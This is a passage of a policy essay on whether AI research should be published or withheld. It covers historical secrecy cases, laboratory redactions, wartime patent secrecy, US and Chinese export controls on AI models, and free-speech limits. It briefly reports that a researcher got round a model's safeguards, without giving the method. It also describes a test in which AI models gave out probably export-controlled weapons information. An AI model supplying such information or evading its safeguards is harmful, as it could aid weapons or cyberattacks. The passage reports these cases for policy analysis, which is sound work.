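AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute this partly to how easily software can be fixed: a company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. They also note that software flaws are common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover a given flaw without help. Security researchers usually tell the company privately, give it time to prepare the patch and then publish.

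The argument fails when one of those conditions is missing. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme example, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

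Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector might identify the fake, but using it could mean monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Grover's developers, who built the model to study machine-written fake news, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards.

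Defenders may also learn little from publication. A large technology company protecting its platform employs many AI researchers, so it is more likely than most attackers to find the relevant insight itself. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that for a significant fraction of AI research, publication does security more harm than good, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

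Their examples date from a time when fake text and voices were the main concern. Models that find software flaws are a different case, because software companies can patch each flaw the model finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed the principle of warning privately before wider release by giving selected organisations early access to such a model. But the training method behind the model cannot be patched. If a company publishes that method, other developers can use it to build their own flaw-finding models, and some of them may not give private warnings first.

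### Three attempts at silence

Physicists, biologists and AI developers have each tried to withhold results they considered dangerous. Their attempts differed in how many people could have published and in what ended the secrecy.

| Case | Who could publish | Who coordinated | How long silence lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Dozens of physicists in several countries | Leo Szilard informally in 1939; an American committee working with journals from 1940 | Weeks in 1939; about five years from 1940 | A French team published in 1939; the US government released an official account in August 1945 |
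| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Two research teams, plus others who had seen the results | A US government advisory board and two journals | About six months | The board reversed its advice and the journals published |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI at first, then anyone able to train a similar model | OpenAI alone | About nine months | OpenAI released the full model after others had built versions |

The nuclear case began with separate decisions to stay silent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might start an explosive chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat first decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

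Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, sought a wider restriction early in 1939, asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published in the spring. The American groups then published too, so one team's refusal was enough to defeat the effort, as the formula would predict.

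The 1940 arrangement was more successful. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, led a committee that reviewed papers on uranium before journals printed them. The journals recorded the date on which they received each withheld paper, so its authors could still claim priority when it appeared after the war. This removed much of the reward for publishing early. It also helped that Germany had occupied France in 1940, that most of the remaining researchers on the Allied side feared the same enemy, and that government secrecy soon replaced the voluntary system. But the absence of papers was itself revealing, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

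Far fewer people held the H5N1 findings, but the findings stayed unpublished for a much shorter time. Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The two teams and many other flu researchers thought that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a workable system for giving them only to people with a legitimate need. The board reviewed revised papers in March 2012 and supported publication, though its members disagreed about the Rotterdam paper. Both papers appeared by the end of June. No author had leaked the details. They were published because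 the board changed its judgement, partly because there was no workable option between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone.

GPT-2 was a language model that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI published a paper about it in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the larger versions, citing the risk of fake news and fake reviews. It described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who built and released their own version to show that withholding was futile. Gokaslan pointed out that in software security the delay before disclosure is often only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that researchers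 needed open access to study the dangers. OpenAI released the largest version in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse by then.

In these cases, restrictions did not last longer when there were fewer holders. OpenAI began as the only holder, but its paper and a moderate amount of computing power were enough for others to build a substitute. The physicists withheld their work for longest because they agreed on the danger, could protect their claims to credit and had few other places to publish. Much of that agreement came from the war, so their success in 1940 is a poor guide to what AI researchers could manage in a competitive market.

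### What AI laboratories publish and withhold

Leading AI companies now withhold much more than OpenAI did in 2019. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Frontier companies still publish test scores, descriptions of their safety tests and risk reports. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will manage severe risks but do not explain how to build its models. Some developers are more open. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model and described the training method in *Nature*.

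Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show what a company may withhold from the public. When its Mythos model improved faster than earlier trends suggested, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's admission that this evidence was its most direct but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because details of the advance were "research-sensitive". Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar arrangement for a risk report from February 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, as well as a private supplement with results from internal monitoring.

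The largest known redaction of this kind came in November 2026, in a METR report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had spent about eleven weeks at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

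Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

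Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports part of this reasoning. Rival developers are in the Goldilocks zone because they have the staff and computers to use a new method immediately but may not have found it themselves. The published conclusion could still help them, since they would learn from it that heavy use of AI in research is likely to be worthwhile, but they would have to find out for themselves which uses matter most.

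The two motives also both favor secrecy, which makes it more durable but harder to judge. A company that withholds a discovery protects its lead, whereas a university researcher who does so gives up credit. Commercial interest therefore keeps p low among the few companies that hold frontier methods, even without an agreement between them. But because the motives coincide, outsiders cannot tell whether a company would withhold a dangerous result that it could profit from publishing. DeepSeek's openness shows that another developer may see its interest differently.

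### The price of wartime patent secrecy

Secrecy can slow useful work along with dangerous work, but the loss is difficult to measure because nobody sees the inventions that would have followed. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) estimated it by studying the US Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War. The office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not receive a patent or disclose the invention without permission, and from 1941 they risked up to two years in prison for unauthorised disclosure. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

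Officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret and public patents would be misleading. On average, later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. Gross used this variation by comparing secret patents with public ones from the same technical class and filing year, and examining how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

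Longer secrecy led to less follow-on invention. Among applicants without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for changes in comparable public patents. In a separate estimate of citation counts, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed but left public, or for companies' citations of their own patents, which secrecy should not have affected. This suggests that secrecy was the cause. The effect was concentrated in inventions filed three to four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work, but later inventors did not permanently lose the ideas.

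After the orders, companies with a high proportion of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts accounted for most of the effect. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks that many cut their research, because he would expect large companies to be more likely to switch to trade secrets. Products also disappeared from the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had gone by 1949.

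The policy appears to have worked. Gross took 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and, for most of them, in a large collection of scanned books. Terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence that the orders, along with other wartime security, kept the inventions out of public view. It cannot show what foreign spies learned or what foreign laboratories discovered on their own.

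Patent secrecy was easier to administer than secrecy in AI research would be. Inventors brought their applications to the government, which could then see who held each invention and send them a secrecy order. A company with a new training method can use it privately without filing anything, and a hobbyist can put one online the same day. The drawbacks of patent secrecy may carry over to AI more easily, because academics and small developers depend heavily on published methods, while a large laboratory can draw on its own unpublished research. Gross notes that established companies may even benefit from secrecy if it holds back their rivals.

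For government contractors, however, Gross found no detectable drop in citations of their secret patents. Contractors could ask permission to share inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the result fits the idea that sharing within a trusted group preserves some follow-on work. Contractors also had a guaranteed customer in the government, which may explain part of the result.

### The cost to safety research

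AI safety research is follow-on work of this kind, since it often requires access to systems and methods that companies keep secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that secrecy is itself a hazard in this field, because errors can survive when outsiders can't check the work. It calls on researchers to register their plans in advance and to release data, intermediate versions of their models and testing software from the start. It also observes that academic practice has moved toward this openness, while the most capable systems remain behind "confidentiality walls".

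Releasing everything would conflict with the case for withholding dangerous methods. An intermediate version of a frontier model is also a usable model, and a full account of why one system improved may explain how to improve another. The conflict is smaller for many safety claims because a company can publish its test questions, scoring rules and failure rates without describing how it trained the model, although questions about biological weapons may need protection. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should set standards for such claims, partly because governments now treat published research as evidence for policy. A conference can enforce standards only on people who want to publish there, so a company that objected could publish its claims in its own report.

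Giving outside reviewers private access is a compromise between full publication and silence. It can reveal mistakes that the public would miss. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". But this arrangement relies heavily on one small organisation. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than was ideal. If the data had been published, other specialists could have tested rival interpretations against it.

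## What can the law do about the transfer of knowledge?

AI companies choose whether to keep their knowledge secret. A government can make secrecy compulsory, usually by requiring an export licence. American export law has covered technical knowledge since 1949, according to a Phenomenal World review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige. In 1976 a panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the Defense Department to worry more about transfers of know-how and less about foreigners taking finished products apart.

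Officials wrote the rules on transferring technical knowledge with blueprints and visiting engineers in mind, and the rules fit AI models poorly. In the United States, the First Amendment also limits the government's power to stop people from publishing.

### "Technology", "software" and the test of purpose

Governments keep lists of military and dual-use items that need a licence, usually with technical thresholds such as a machine's precision. The lists cover knowledge as either "technology" or "software". SIPRI explains that, under the Wassenaar definitions, technology is the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, which for AI could include algorithms, training data and trained models. But technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach or exceed the performance that put the item on the list. Software needs a licence if it is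 itself listed, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

Suppose a control list covers missile seekers that can recognise vehicles with at least a certain accuracy. An engineer could build the recognition system with a standard learning algorithm that is also used to sort photographs. The algorithm is useful for the seeker but doesn't lift it above the accuracy threshold, so it would probably fail the "required" test. A set of radar images of tanks, labelled for this purpose, is much more closely connected to the seeker, and a model trained on those images is even more so.

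SIPRI suggests that exporters check whether the intended use becomes clearer as they move from algorithm to data to finished model. Many arms manufacturers commission their own datasets, which helps because the purpose of such data is easier to establish. However, national authorities differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so the same model might need a licence in one country but not in another.

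The existing tests work badly for general-purpose models. A frontier model may be able to find software flaws or explain laboratory methods even though its developer did not design it for any listed item, and SIPRI warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. A government can avoid the question of purpose by listing models according to a property such as the amount of computing power used to train them. The United States did this in 2025, and China proposed it in 2026. SIPRI recommends narrower additions, such as entries for facial recognition systems, and official guidance on when data and models meet the existing tests.

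### What the exemptions leave out

Export rules generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. American rules have an exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university group can lose this protection if it accepts a sponsor's right to keep the results secret. Exempting public information makes practical sense because a licence requirement would do little to keep it from foreigners but would hamper research and debate.

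The exemptions mean that publication can free information from control. A company may need a licence to send a secret, listed technique to one engineer abroad, but once it has lawfully published the technique, readers can pass it on freely. Export law therefore mainly reinforces secrecy that a company already wants. It does much less to restrain a developer who prefers to publish, although publication spreads the knowledge further than any single export could.

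Catch-all controls cover items that are not on any list. According to SIPRI, they apply when software or technology is destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. They suit general-purpose AI better than the lists do because they depend on the buyer's plans. But the exporter or the government has to know those plans. They can know them when there is a single customer under contract, but not when thousands of people download anonymously.

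Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when nothing physical crosses a border. SIPRI says enforcement then relies on investigations and specialised audits that use digital forensics. It also relies on exporters policing themselves, and some researchers do not realise they are exporters. A frontier company can employ lawyers, restrict access to files and keep records for an auditor, but a hobbyist with the same method probably has no compliance programme and may never have heard of the rules.

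The recipient's nationality matters as well as their location. A US company may be free to share an item with a Canadian in Canada but need a licence to share it with a South African colleague in its own office. The second transfer is a deemed export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

### Can a model's answer be an export?

A hosted model's weights can stay on an American server while its answers go to users worldwide. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already covers some of those answers. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use ones. Both define controlled information by what it helps people make or use, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer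 or a model wrote it.

The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested whether AI models can produce export-controlled technical information. It worked with an ITAR specialist who had classified such information for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapon, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not show whether the designs would work.

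The obvious objection is that models learn largely from public text, which the law exempts. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that has never been published. It adds that information enters the public domain under ITAR only through certain routes, such as bookshops and libraries, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The first argument is the most persuasive because it concerns new information. There is still a good case for exempting an answer that only restates a textbook, even though only one person receives it.

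Just Security argues that if some answers are exports, the exporter must be the company that runs the model, since the user is the recipient and the company decides who gets access. Civil liability under these rules doesn't require fault, so a company could be liable even when a user tricked the model. But the company has no reliable way to comply. Classifying technical information can take a specialist hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. A model would have to do this in seconds, and also determine whether anyone had already published the information.

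Blocking whole subjects would make a model much less useful for ordinary engineering. Just Security therefore argues that the two agencies should concentrate on the most sensitive fields and consider what foreign models already provide. For models that companies use internally, it recommends the methods that defence contractors and universities already use, such as access restrictions, staff training and logs. The theory is much less useful against open-weight models, because they have no provider that sends or withholds answers.

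### The weights rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the US control list under entry 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation was enough to bring a model under the rule, so the government no longer had to show that anyone had designed it for a weapon.

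The rule did not apply to published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, says that several analysts called this a loophole, because the government was restricting the most carefully guarded models while anyone could download others. The exemption was consistent with the rest of export law, but it meant the rule could delay the spread of a capability only until a developer published a comparable model.

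The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department was not enforcing entry 4E091. In practice the United States went back to controlling AI mainly through chips.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

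On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round those safeguards.

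The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could give people a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about, and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic took both models offline within hours for everyone, including American customers, because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff.

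Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it now needs a licence, without public notice or comment. The department cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence uses, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 was an odd choice because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

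#### Is access a "release"?

The order's strength depended partly on what Anthropic would be exporting. The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected little more than Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein thinks particular answers might also qualify, for instance if they supplied information necessary for a cyberattack tool on the control list. The order instead restricted access to the running model, which is the most doubtful to classify as technology.

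A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that sending a model a question and reading the reply does not release the model, since the user never sees its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

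The department could answer that distillation lets a rival extract some of a model's abilities through its replies. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, with difficulty, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a company that distils a model can acquire a working substitute without reconstructing the original. The security concern may therefore be greater than it is for object code, but that does not give the department authority the regulation doesn't grant.

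The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. According to Rozenshtein, the House thought it necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to American online software. He still considered the order's legal framework plausible, at least on its face, while Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain".

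Sanctions law would not have been an easy alternative. The Treasury has restricted some cloud services for Russia under emergency powers, but the statute that grants those powers exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

#### Withdrawal without a ruling

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter, which Reddie quotes, still described access in terms of exports and deemed exports, so the department had not given up its interpretation. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5.

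Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and no court decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the firm, which represented Legion, as saying that companies would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

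The order showed that a government willing to accept the disruption can quickly stop the use of a hosted model by sending one letter to one company. A letter could not have stopped the use of an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

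Officials may not always need a formal order. During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. A request leaves a dissatisfied customer with less to challenge in court than a formal order would, but it works only with companies that have reasons to cooperate.

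### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business.

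JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that the draft would prohibit companies from exporting and seventeen that would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the main entries. The prohibited group includes:

- technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
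- models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data, and then offered as a service;
- high-performance agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for use in highly sensitive settings.

The restricted group is broader and includes AI tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, methods of linking more than 10,000 AI processors, and models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. JT&N notes that a model can fall outside the last entry if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, or if the data is lawfully available to the public.

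Frontier models have their own entry, which covers their weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. The entry therefore restricts knowledge of how to build a model as well as the finished product. It applies to any model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities or other measures.

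The tests differ greatly in how many models they cover. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often use a design in which only part of a very large model is used for each question, so parameter count is a better guide to their leading models than operations. But developers could keep a model just below the parameter limit. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply, because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings on measures as different as safety and volume of use.

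#### Four ways to take a model abroad

Under the draft, licensing would depend on how a model leaves China. A company with a restricted model could serve foreign customers through an app or programming interface without an export licence, but would need one to install the model on a customer's servers abroad. It could qualify for automatic licensing if it ran the model on its own cloud servers abroad or released the weights for anyone to download. Technology already in the public domain would be outside the controls.

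The ministry's position on remote access is the opposite of the one the Commerce Department took in June. The ministry counts a transfer as an export only if the restricted technology itself leaves China, so a user who only receives a model's answers has not received an export. The Chinese rule is therefore easier for companies to follow, but it does nothing to prevent distillation or harmful use of a hosted model.

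| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet any of three tests of size or performance, plus other categories |
| Remote use by foreigners | Not the target of the weights control | Barred | Allowed without an export licence |
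| Open release of weights | Exempt | Not at issue | Automatic licensing for restricted models |
| Position in early December 2026 | Rescission announced in May 2025 | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 | Draft, with interim registration in force |

Global Times reports the ministry's assurance that automatic licensing would let open releases proceed upon registration. Developers would therefore face little delay, but the government would learn of a release and have a chance to object before the weights became public. The American weights rule did not require this advance notice.

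Since the day the ministries published the draft, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or put it under the control of a foreign owner. This interim requirement applies until the final catalogue comes into force. The last case covers deals such as Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed that deal after a security review. Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register.

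IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests that the registration system had not stopped open publication by late October, though the broadcaster has an interest in presenting the process as smooth.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have settled the final list. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, says the final scope is still to come. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published two days later, also treats the text as a proposal.

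The draft serves more than one purpose. The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from non-state attackers and ensure that people remain in control of AI. ChinaTalk reads the entries on frontier models and chips mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and those on training data and cyberattacks as protection for the state. An entry on translating minority languages has little to do with catastrophic misuse.

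### Two cases about publishing technical information

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits the US government's power to restrict publication itself. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning an order or licence requirement that blocks speech before it reaches anyone. They have rarely had to decide how the First Amendment applies to dangerous technical knowledge.

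*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the main example of a judge allowing the government to block publication in advance. When the government learned that *The Progressive* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, it sued under the Atomic Energy Act. That law restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He considered that harm irreversible and barred publication in March 1979.

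The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, wrote a letter containing much of the same information and sent copies to newspapers. After a paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article in November. The court could restrain the defendant but not other people who had worked out the same information.

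The ruling is a weak precedent for AI. It came from a trial court, no appeals court reviewed it, and it rested on a statute about nuclear weapons. If the government asked a judge to block a paper on training methods, it would have no equivalent statute to rely on and would find it much harder to identify one irreversible harm the paper would cause.

*Bernstein v. United States* concerned Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before putting the program online. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. The government moved most commercial encryption to the less restrictive Commerce list later that year,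 but still required licences for many exports.

A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. In 2003, a judge dismissed what was left of the case. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

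The government has since tried to avoid a ruling in the same way. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, challenged export rules that restricted their publication. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), government lawyers argued that the publisher's claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files under ITAR. When a government drops a rule before an appeals court can judge it, the challengers may be free to publish, but other publishers still do not know what a future rule could lawfully forbid.

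### Are model weights speech?

*Bernstein* and *Junger* dealt with source code, which people write and read. Training produces model weights, and nobody can learn much from looking at them directly. A court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If this is right, the government would have more freedom to restrict the release of a model's weights than to stop a researcher from explaining how to train one.

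An essay in Lawfare makes the opposing argument that language models are models of expressive activity, with a clear claim to count as "pure speech". On that view, a restriction aimed at a model's content would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. The essay acknowledges that the point is contestable.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases a First Amendment argument on a model's outputs rather than its weights. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set limits on a model's behaviour. The Supreme Court recently recognised a similar right to editorial control for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

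Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model can produce opinions that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds. Such an answer is hard to describe as one person communicating with another, which weakens the claim that the company is speaking through the model. The reply is less effective against the right to receive information, because a reader may value an answer that no person intended. But that right supports a user's access to a hosted model better than it supports a developer's freedom to publish weights, since most users can get the same answers without having the weights.

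The case for protecting weights as speech is strongest when researchers share them to study how a model works. It is weaker when someone distributes them so that others can run a harmful tool, because the government can then argue that it is restricting what the file does, not any idea it expresses. Courts have generally allowed more regulation on that ground. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

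Since the answer is uncertain, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections from the start. When governments have required licences for speech in other settings, such as film censorship, the Supreme Court has required a quick decision, prompt court review, and clear standards so that officials cannot favour the speakers they like. The letter of 12 June offered Anthropic none of these protections. A system that included them would take longer to restrict a hosted model, but it would be more likely to survive a lawsuit, and a developer planning to release weights would know in advance what the government could refuse.

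## Can the people who hold the knowledge be restricted or monitored?

A researcher who leaves a frontier company takes along years of judgement about which experiments to try and how to rescue a failing training run. Publication rules and export licences do not apply to that judgement until the researcher writes it down or explains it to someone, and a rival can obtain it by hiring the researcher. Governments and companies have therefore tried to control where people with AI expertise work and travel. Some researchers also propose a treaty that would forbid certain kinds of AI research.

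### How many people hold the knowledge

Scher's range, from thousands to tens of millions of people, comes from an earlier draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The range is based mostly on public head counts.

| People counted | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Those critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model |
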